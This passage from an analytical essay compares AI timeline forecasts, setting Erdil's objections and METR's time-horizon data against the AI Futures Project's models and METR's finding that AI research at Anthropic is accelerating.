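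Whitfill and Wu then accounted for growth in model size. Testing an idea at close to full scale takes far more compute when the best models are larger, so cheaper chips may not let researchers run more of these tests. When Whitfill and Wu counted near-full-scale experiments instead of raw compute, they estimated the elasticity at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this estimate was statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that adding researchers without adding experiments achieves nothing.

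Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations and no direct data on research compute, so they assumed that every company used a third as much compute for research as for training each year. This assumption fixes the number of large experiments in advance, which they warn could make the second estimate badly wrong. Their staff numbers also include people who don't do research.

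The comparison does show that the dispute depends on whether small experiments are a good guide to large models. If they are, AI researchers can make a lot of progress with the chips they have, but not if important ideas need near-full-scale tests. Better algorithms don't remove the need for such tests, because they make training the final model more efficient by as much as they do experiments. It would help if AI became steadily better than people at predicting large-scale results from small experiments.

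### Erdil's objections

In the April 2025 article, Erdil argued that a shortage of experiments and data would probably end any acceleration that came from thinking alone. He also expected research to be as messy as other remote work and about as hard to automate. In that case, AI would take over research at about the same time as other jobs, too late to speed up their automation.

Erdil's remaining objection is that forecasters usually assume a better algorithm saves compute equally for small and large models. Erdil, who had helped to measure these savings, thought that most of the important improvements took a lot of compute to discover and worked only at large scale. A company with a fixed stock of chips might therefore run out of useful discoveries long before it reached any theoretical limit on software efficiency.

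Erdil described these arguments as "not very strong". He gave about a 10% chance that, at some point in the next decade, algorithmic progress would become ten times as fast for at least a few months while the world's stock of compute no more than doubled. He thought a software-only singularity would be about as likely as not if his objections were wrong, so the 10% implies roughly a one in five chance that they are wrong.

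Some of the supporting evidence is weak. Erdil and Barnett judged that only six of the 14 tasks in an official description of medical scientists' work required abstract reasoning alone. But several of the others involved handling toxic materials or tissue samples, which AI researchers never do. They also pointed out that experimental compute and software efficiency had each grown three- to fourfold a year in AI, faster than in other software fields. This could mean that experiments drive progress, or that a booming field attracts both chips and talented people.

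AI has since become much better at the parts of research that are easy to check. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes software projects in which AI did what looked like 3 to 12 months of human work. It could write its own tests and keep correcting mistakes until the program passed. Most AI research is harder to check, because it takes an expensive experiment or good judgement to tell whether a result is right. On one AI research problem, the same setup made a few days' to just over a week's worth of progress. It chose ideas poorly and spent a lot of time waiting for experiments.

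This supports Erdil's view that the whole job is hard to automate, but research can speed up before the whole job is automated. According to Redwood Research, a lot of progress at AI companies seems to come from fairly uninspired research, so fast AI engineers with mediocre judgement could help greatly while people supplied the ideas. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models a similar process, though it deliberately leaves out experiments. As AI improves, each chip does more research and the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks. Those tasks still limit total research output, so the feedback loop depends on how quickly their share falls.

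### Why GATE rules it out

In GATE, AI can speed up research only by bringing in more money. At the default settings, making software progress ten times as fast in 2025 would take about 14 million times as much research spending. If spending started at $5 billion, it would have to rise to more than 600 times world output.

Potlogea and Ho describe a software-only singularity in GATE's terms as software improving by several orders of magnitude within a year. The model could produce this only if the whole economy grew absurdly fast, for example by more than 1,000% a year. In most accounts of such an event, AI improves rapidly while the rest of the economy has hardly changed. GATE's design rules out that scenario, so its results are not evidence against it.

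### Growth from broad automation

Erdil expects runaway growth to come from automating ordinary work instead, which he and Barnett call a "general automation explosion". In this scenario, AI takes over more jobs across the economy, output rises, and companies reinvest it in machines, chips and factories. Productivity also improves as people and AI learn from doing the work. This loop produces more chips and data as well as more thinking, so a shortage of experiments doesn't stop it.

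Erdil and Barnett's main evidence is that formal research has contributed surprisingly little to growth. Output per hour in the United States grew by about 1.9% a year between 1988 and 2022. They attribute about 0.2 percentage points of this to private research and a similar amount to public research, together about a fifth of the growth. About half came from giving workers more machines and other capital. The country also spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research, so automating ordinary work should be worth far more than automating research.

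Erdil concludes that fast growth can't bring automation forward, because fast growth starts only after automation. But a software-only singularity could begin in one company's data centres while most people still had their jobs, and then quickly automate the remaining jobs.

But Erdil's timing is too strict even under GATE's assumptions, where growth can exceed 20% a year once AI can do 30% of tasks. The extra output could then pay for the compute needed to automate the rest. Sales of AI services already help pay for chips, long before AI has automated most work.

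The evidence about past growth suggests that most of AI's economic value will come from ordinary jobs, but not that AI research will have little effect on when AI takes over those jobs. Automated AI research might add almost nothing to output directly and still speed up the arrival of the models that do those jobs by years.

### AI that thinks faster than people

Erdil's argument mostly treats an AI worker as equivalent to a human one. A critic objected that this ignores AI much faster and smarter than any person. A few hundred thousand copies running at 50 times human speed would do as much thinking as more than 10 million people. The critic imagined a civilisation in which everyone's brain ran 50 times slower and the cleverest person was as clever as today's median, and argued that its technology would surely advance much more slowly than ours.

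Erdil could accept this and still deny that faster thinking would help much. If research needs both thinking and experiments, slowing everyone's thinking may do great harm even if speeding it up would bring little benefit. But this requires the present balance between researchers and chips to be close to the point where extra thinking stops helping, and it isn't obvious why it should be. The imagined civilisation is also a poor test of AI research alone, since the people who make its chips would be slower too.

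Making researchers think faster has an advantage over adding more of them. When λ is 0.4, ten times as many researchers make progress only 2.5 times as fast, partly because they duplicate one another's work. One researcher who thinks ten times as fast avoids much of that loss. AI companies can already pay extra to run models at more than ten times the usual speed, so they could put very fast AI on research before they had enough chips to replace every remote worker. Erdil's estimate of how much compute AI workers will need doesn't allow for this, because it concerns automating everything at once. Faster thinking still wouldn't make a training run finish sooner.

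### Progress at Anthropic

The most direct evidence that AI is speeding up AI research comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent 11 weeks inside the company, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on test scores, training compute and staffing. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

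METR measured how fast Anthropic's models are improving with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times.

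Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that other companies tune their models more closely to the tests. The Anthropic data also included unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a single jump with no lasting change in pace could explain the results for the public models alone, but not those for the internal models.

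Faster hardware growth could also explain the acceleration. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused it, but extra chips for experiments could also speed up research, and Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of bottlenecks. Training compute also kept growing at its usual rapid rate, so the finding shows that progress can accelerate without faster hardware growth, but it doesn't show that progress can accelerate without any hardware growth.

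METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) take this to mean that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, the chance of such a large effect by November was below 4% even in their most aggressive model.

The 80% is the weakest part of METR's case, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. Other causes certainly contributed at first. METR thought that factors other than AI had probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025. In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models. Anthropic, quoted in *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, also credited human research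 for the jump in ability that came with its model Mythos Preview. Anthropic had interviewed the people involved, who said they had made the advances without significant help from AI.

Anthropic's own measurements show how quickly AI's role then grew. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of how much of the company's research and development AI carries out. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) explains the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from its July work records, internal messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of work, and a separate Claude model graded AI's role on a six-level scale devised by Epoch AI.

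By August 2026, Claude was leading 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. Leading means that AI completes most of a task from general instructions while people supervise. AI was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work, but did none of it with full autonomy. Claude investigated and graded the tasks itself, so it could have overestimated its own role, but that error would have to have grown enormously since February to explain the rise.

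The index measures who does the work, so more hardware can't directly explain the 26%. More chips did help indirectly, because more compute lets a company train better models and run more agents. The index also doesn't measure how much faster the work gets done. If Claude had finished its 26% instantly and the rest had taken as long as before, staff would have got through their work only about 1.35 times as fast. Any larger gain must come mostly from tasks that people and AI do together.

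Anthropic reported that its staff were adding eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated from this figure that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's output, though not all of Kwa's colleagues there agree. The calculation uses standard economic assumptions and also assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old.

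Researchers may now be working far more than twice as fast. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) starts from the fact that a model's abilities depend on both training compute and algorithms. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double. Cotra widens this range to 2 to 3 times because METR's estimate is uncertain. If researchers' work and experiments are equally important, with an elasticity of 1, the researchers' work must then be 4 to 9 times as fast.

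Ideas have also become harder to find during the months of rapid progress, which raises Cotra's estimate to about 10. Anthropic staff informally reported a speed-up of about 12. These figures are hard to reconcile with the index unless AI also greatly speeds up the work it shares with people. Even if the 26% now took no time, people and AI would have to do everything else more than seven times as fast to reach a tenfold speed-up.

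The estimates also roughly test the bottleneck that Erdil and Barnett described. With an elasticity of 0.7 and a λ of 0.4, a shortage of experiments would keep algorithms from improving more than 1.9 times as fast, which is slightly below Cotra's range. If faster thinking avoids the losses from duplicated work, the limit rises to about five times. METR's central estimate therefore counts against the most severe version of the bottleneck, but Anthropic could still run into a milder one before reaching Erdil's tenfold acceleration.

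The world's stock of compute takes about nine months to double, so a few months of tenfold progress would meet Erdil's condition about hardware even if chip production continued as usual. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although Anthropic's researchers had seen "signs of life".

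## Why scenario forecasts give earlier dates

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), published in the same month as Erdil's article, described a future in which AI automates programming early in 2027 and surpasses people at all mental work within about another year. Forecasters who give such early dates do so partly because they expect automated research to speed up everything else, but more importantly because they expect the fast growth of recent years to continue or accelerate, whereas Erdil expects it to slow.

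### Where the year 2027 came from

Work on the scenario began in early 2024, according to AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, an interview with one of the scenario's five authors. Kokotajlo's median for AI that could do all human work was then roughly 2027. Kokotajlo thought AI was already very good at most things other than "long-horizon agency", the ability to keep making progress on a task with many steps. Kokotajlo's median had moved later by the time the team published, but they kept the year because changing it would have meant rewriting much of the story.

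Kokotajlo and colleagues explained in a note added in November 2025 that 2027 was their most likely single year and that their medians were later. Someone can give 2027 a better chance than any other year and still expect AI to arrive after 2030, because the probability is spread over many later years. The numerical forecasts the team published with the story are therefore fairer to compare with Erdil's 2045 than the year in the story's title.

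### From time horizons to an Automated Coder

Those numbers start from METR's time horizons. METR gives human experts and AI agents the same tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times the experts. It then fits a curve showing how an agent's success rate falls as tasks take people longer. The time horizon is the human completion time at which the curve crosses 50%. It measures task difficulty, not how long an AI can work alone. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they can do.

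METR's first paper on horizons, from March 2025, found that they had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that pace they would reach a working month, or 167 hours, around 2030. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the recent doubling time at about 3.6 months. The best public models reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks, compared with about an hour in March 2025. METR needed longer tasks because its old set gave unreliable results above 16 hours.

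The AI Futures Project turns this trend into a date by guessing how long a horizon an Automated Coder would need. An Automated Coder is an AI so useful that an AI company would sooner lay off all its human programmers than stop using it for programming. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, from December 2025, then adjusts the trend for three possibilities: growth in computing power and research staff may slow, which would delay the date; AI may speed up its own development, which would bring the date forward; and each doubling of the horizon may be easier than the last.

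The third adjustment makes the trend steeper than exponential. The argument for it is that AI able to beat people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, so if such AI is possible, the curve must eventually shoot upwards. Suppose the next doubling takes 3.6 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. The doublings then add up to

3.6 / 0.1 = 36 months

and the horizon becomes infinite after three years. A steady exponential never gets there.

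### From programming to all white-collar work

After AI has automated programming, the next stage of the model concerns AI's "research taste", meaning its skill at choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. An AI whose research taste matches that of the best human researcher is a "superhuman AI researcher", and a company that has one no longer needs human researchers. The last stages are AI that is at least as good as top experts at virtually all mental work, and then superintelligence.

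The model includes Erdil's main objection to this kind of feedback, the shortage of computing power for experiments. Faster programming helps less and less as experiments become the bottleneck. With Lifland's median settings, each doubling of research speed takes 20% longer than the last, so better research taste alone doesn't cause runaway progress, but in 38% of simulations it does. The company's stock of chips can also grow in the model, so progress can stay fast without a software-only singularity. Lifland gave a 60% chance that superintelligence would follow an Automated Coder within three years, and a 30% chance that it would follow within one.

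### Revisions in both directions

The team's medians moved later during 2025 and then earlier in each update of 2026.

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder, slightly stronger than an Automated Coder | – | 2030 |
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | 2030 | Mid-2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
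| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably in 2027 | Probably in 2027 |

The move to later dates came mainly from corrections to the model. With median settings and a steepening trend, the version published with *AI 2027* gave January 2027 for a superhuman coder, and its replacement gave December 2031. About two of the five years came from reducing how much AI speeds up research before it can do all the programming. The old version ignored diminishing returns to software research and contained a bug. Adding computing power for experiments to the model accounted for another year, and slower growth in chips and staff for about a year. Revised estimates of the horizon trend accounted for the rest. At least three of the five years therefore came from the kinds of limits that Erdil emphasised.

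New evidence drove the 2026 revisions. A small change in January put Kokotajlo's median at late 2029, and in April the AI Futures Project moved it to mid-2028. Kokotajlo had shortened the estimated doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. Impressed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, he had also cut the horizon that an Automated Coder would need, at 80% reliability, from three years to one. With a doubling every four months, the second change makes the date about half a year earlier.

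The team also checks its scenario against events. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, an estimate they later raised to 75%. AI's effect on the speed of research lagged furthest behind.

### Programmers' speed and AI revenue

By August the team considered time horizons a weak basis for forecasting, because nobody knew which horizon corresponded to an Automated Coder. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two other ways of estimating the date.

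One method extrapolates how much AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. If AI makes them u times as fast, the method assumes that u − 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that u was 2, that u − 1 doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to a u of 20. On these estimates, u − 1 has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028.

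The starting value is very uncertain. Anthropic's employees reported a fourfold speed-up in April 2026, while a METR study found only 1.04 to 1.2 times. METR thought its result was too low, because programmers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. But using a starting value of 1.2 instead of 4 only moves the date from autumn 2027 to spring 2029. The assumption that growth stays exponential matters more, and the main evidence for it is a series of staff surveys at one company.

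The second addition links the leading AI developer's revenue to the ability of its models, then estimates how much revenue a company would have when it first built an Automated Coder. Lifland and colleagues assumed that revenue is currently growing five to seven times a year, less than Anthropic's recent tenfold growth, because they expected a slowdown. Erdil also extrapolated revenue, but to the point where it equals the wages of all remote workers. An Automated Coder could appear when revenue is far lower, so Lifland and colleagues' method covers fewer doublings and leaves less time for growth to slow.

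Kokotajlo found it encouraging that all three methods gave nearly the same date, since their settings were guessed before the results were known. But one person guessed all the settings, and the team acknowledged that they might have unintentionally leaned towards their existing views. Halstead's median for an Automated Coder was January 2029, between the other two. Since August the forecasts have assumed that AI develops as fast as technically feasible, so they leave out any delay from regulation or a voluntary pause.

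### The November forecast

Forecasters then moved their dates much earlier because METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. On 10 November, Lifland and colleagues predicted that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed development. They gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, had given only an even chance that the superhuman researcher would arrive before 2029.

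The team estimated the date in several ways. Extending the recent growth in AI's research taste in a straight line gave July or September 2027. Extending Anthropic's record of how much of its research AI carries out gave late 2027, and employees' own estimates of their speed-up gave mid-2028. For another estimate, the team kept only the model runs in which AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast by November 2026, as METR's report implied. The median of those runs was February 2027, but it moved later when the runs also had to match a more modest speed-up in May.

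Nearly all of these methods use data from Anthropic, so they are less independent than one might expect from their number. METR wrote that much of the evidence Anthropic had redacted was open to several plausible interpretations. Lifland and colleagues also couldn't establish why their August model had made such a large speed-up look so unlikely. Such a large error is a good reason to change a forecast, but also to be cautious about the new one.

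### Checkable tasks and real work

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects that people share METR's chart as if it showed that AI will soon replace a large share of knowledge workers, a claim METR doesn't make. METR's tasks are self-contained and a computer can grade them. Its human experts know as little about the background as a new employee would, so someone who knew the project would often be faster. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found that time horizons differed enormously between fields. Progress wasn't clearly slower than exponential in any of them, but in self-driving the horizon doubled only about every 20 months.

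METR's November 2026 update included some tasks that depend on judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), AI models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI likewise warned that the acceleration it had found was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers, and might not extend to other work.

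The AI Futures Project reasonably replies that its forecasts don't require AI to learn every job directly. AI would only have to automate programming and then AI research, which would find ways to teach AI the rest. That makes the narrow range of METR's tasks less of a problem for the programming step, but it is a serious problem for the research step, because AI researchers have to design useful tests.

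Data from inside AI companies suggest that horizons are shorter even for ordinary research work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's trend with figures from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. If the extrapolated and internal horizons both kept growing at METR's latest rate, this gap would delay real work by only about a year and a half, so its present size matters less to the forecasts than whether it is growing. Naam found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the extrapolations between June and October, so the delay may be getting longer. Redwood Research estimated a much smaller gap, a factor of two or three for randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies, and saw no sign that it was widening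 rapidly. Naam used extrapolated horizons rather than measured ones, which could explain part of the difference between the two estimates.

The measured trend has held up well to statistical checks. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) accounts for failed human attempts and for uncertainty in how long humans took on the tasks. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, although individual horizons could be wrong by a factor of two or more. METR may have recruited more skilled people for the harder tasks, and this possible bias remains untested.

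Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people anywhere from 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This makes some of the earlier growth less impressive, but the best models had passed 30 minutes by March 2025, so it can't explain the growth since then.

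### The two approaches compared

| | Erdil, April 2025 | AI Futures Project, December 2025 to November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Milestone | AI can do all remote work | Automated Coder, then superhuman AI researcher, then AI that can do all white-collar work |
| Trend extrapolated | Nvidia's revenue, with growth slowing by about 30% at each doubling | Time horizons, with each doubling easier than the last; since August also programmers' speed-up and the leading AI developer's revenue |
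| Gains from reasoning models | Part of a move towards abilities that cost more computing power to use | Part of the measured trend, and perhaps a temporary boost |
| Research feedback | Probably weak, because experiments and data run short | Central, though a shortage of experiments limits it |
| Compute needed | At first, at least as much per AI worker as a human brain | No fixed amount per worker; the extrapolated trends set the effective compute an Automated Coder needs |
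| Messy work | A major obstacle that benchmarks hide | Not modelled separately; automated research should overcome it |

Kokotajlo attributed the faster growth since 2024 to companies greatly expanding reinforcement learning. They couldn't keep expanding it at the same pace once it took up most of their training compute, so in December 2025 Kokotajlo thought a slowdown within a year or two was more likely than not. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay from early 2026, put growth in horizons at about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024, and also expected it to slow in 2026 or 2027. There was no sign of the slowdown by November 2026, since a doubling time of 3.6 months is still tenfold growth a year.

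### How much of the gap comes from the milestone

In August 2026, Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder was about 17 years earlier than Erdil's for all remote work, which is a different milestone. Kokotajlo's median for AI that can do all white-collar work, which is much more similar to Erdil's milestone, was around the start of 2029. By Kokotajlo's estimates, the choice of milestone explains little more than a year of the gap.

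The forecasts answer different questions, which would explain more of the gap on Erdil's view, because Erdil expects programming to be among the first remote jobs that AI takes over and doubts that the others would quickly follow. The forecasts were also made 16 months apart, so some of the gap may reflect news that Erdil hadn't seen. But in Habryka's dialogue of November 2023, Kokotajlo and Erdil answered the same question at the same time, and their medians were 36 years apart. Most of the disagreement is therefore about how AI will develop.

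### Which belief matters most

We can estimate the effect of each belief by changing one at a time. With Kokotajlo's settings of December 2025, replacing the steepening trend with a steady exponential moved the forecast date for the Automated Coder from 2029 to 2034. Also shortening the doubling time to four months brought it back to 2030. In a METR note (2026), one of the original horizon paper's main authors writes that the setting for how much easier each doubling gets can move the date anywhere between 2028 and 2050. There is little data for choosing this setting. The AI Futures Project has reported no other single change that moves the date nearly as much.

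The required horizon is also a guess. In its note, METR asks what a three-year horizon would mean for an AI. Such an AI might be able to replace someone on a three-year project while getting the usual feedback from a manager, or it might need no manager at all. METR has no tasks that involve working with a person, so we can't tell from its data which is right.

The next table shows how the two guesses interact. It starts from 27 hours in November 2026, with the next doubling taking 3.6 months. The last column uses the slowdown from Erdil's revenue calculation, so each doubling takes 43% longer than the one before. These dates are not forecasts by either side.

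| Horizon needed, in working time | Each doubling 10% quicker | Steady doubling | Erdil's slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 2027 | 2027 | Around the start of 2028 |
| 1 year | 2028 | 2028 | 2032 |
| 3 years | 2028 | 2029 | 2037 |
| 100 years | 2029 | 2030 | 2095 |

Nobody knows how long a time horizon AI needs to do a job. This uncertainty matters a great deal if horizon growth slows as Erdil expects, but little if it doesn't, because even requiring a 100-year horizon then adds only about three years to the shortest wait. The table uses horizons at 50% reliability, and those at 80% are shorter. If they are a fifth as long, the dates that assume steady growth become about eight months later.

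The early dates depend more on how fast horizons grow than on AI speeding up research. Even if AI never speeds up research, horizons could keep doubling every 3.6 months. At that pace, the much shorter horizons for using a computer by sight would reach today's software horizons in about two years, so AI could still reach long horizons on screen-based work by around 2031. Other messy skills might take longer, but they would take until 2045 only if progress slowed a great deal or some skills didn't follow the trend at all.

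The two beliefs aren't fully separate, since AI that speeds up research is one of the best reasons to expect that growth won't slow. Still, removing the assumed slowdown from Erdil's own revenue calculation also shortens the wait it forecasts, from 26 years to seven. Whether growth slows therefore seems to matter most on both sides, and up to November 2026 the horizon trend was much closer to steady growth than to Erdil's slowdown.

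### Forecasts between the two

In FutureSearch's chart, most forecasters fall between Kokotajlo at one end and Besiroglu and Erdil at the other. These 12 forecasters and groups include Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, Cotra and the forecasting site Metaculus. GATE's date of 2034 would also fall in this range. Erdil's date of 2045 is close to the median of 2047 that AI researchers gave in a large 2023 survey for machines that outperform people at every task. When the question was about automating all occupations, the median was 2116, so the answers depended heavily on the wording.

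In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the longest time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours. By March, after Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, Cotra called that forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). METR's November figure of 27 hours was close to the original forecast, though the new tasks make the comparison inexact.

METR's report on Anthropic led several people to expect earlier dates. Cotra calculated that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Patel, the podcaster who invested in Mechanize, now expects superintelligence by 2030. Mowshowitz put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, but would be surprised not to see something close to one by the end of 2028 if nobody slows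 development. He also thought some people were overreacting to METR's report, which he said mostly confirmed what AI companies had been saying for months.

The forecasts overlap more than one would expect from their medians. In August 2026 Lifland gave a 10% chance that even an Automated Coder would arrive after October 2070. Erdil had put the chance of full automation of remote work by 2035 at around 30%.
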